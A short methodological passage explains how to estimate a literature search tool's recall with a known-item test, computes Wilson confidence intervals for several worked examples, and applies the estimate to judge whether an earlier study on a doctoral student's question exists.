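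A known-item test extends the earlier check of forum coverage from an index to a whole search. The researcher lists known works without using the tool she wants to test, then searches for the topic instead of the exact titles. If the tool finds 13 of 20, its estimated recall is 65%. With p as the share found, n as the number of works and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

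For 13 of 20, the interval runs from about 43% to 82%. Finding 52 of 80 would give the same estimate with a narrower interval, from 54% to 75%. Both intervals account only for chance and don't correct for the bias toward better-known works.

The list should include obscure works, criticism and forum posts, and she should count each type separately. If the tool found nine of ten papers but only four of ten posts, the overall 65% would hide its serious weakness on posts. With only ten works of each type, the confidence intervals would be wide, at 60% to 98% for papers and 17% to 69% for posts.

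Suppose the doctoral student gives even odds that one earlier study of her question exists, and her search finds none. With a recall of 65%, the chance that no such study exists rises from 50% to 74%. Across the interval for recall, that chance ranges from 64% to 85%. She could reasonably run a small pilot experiment on those odds, but she should ask a few people in the field before committing a year to the project.
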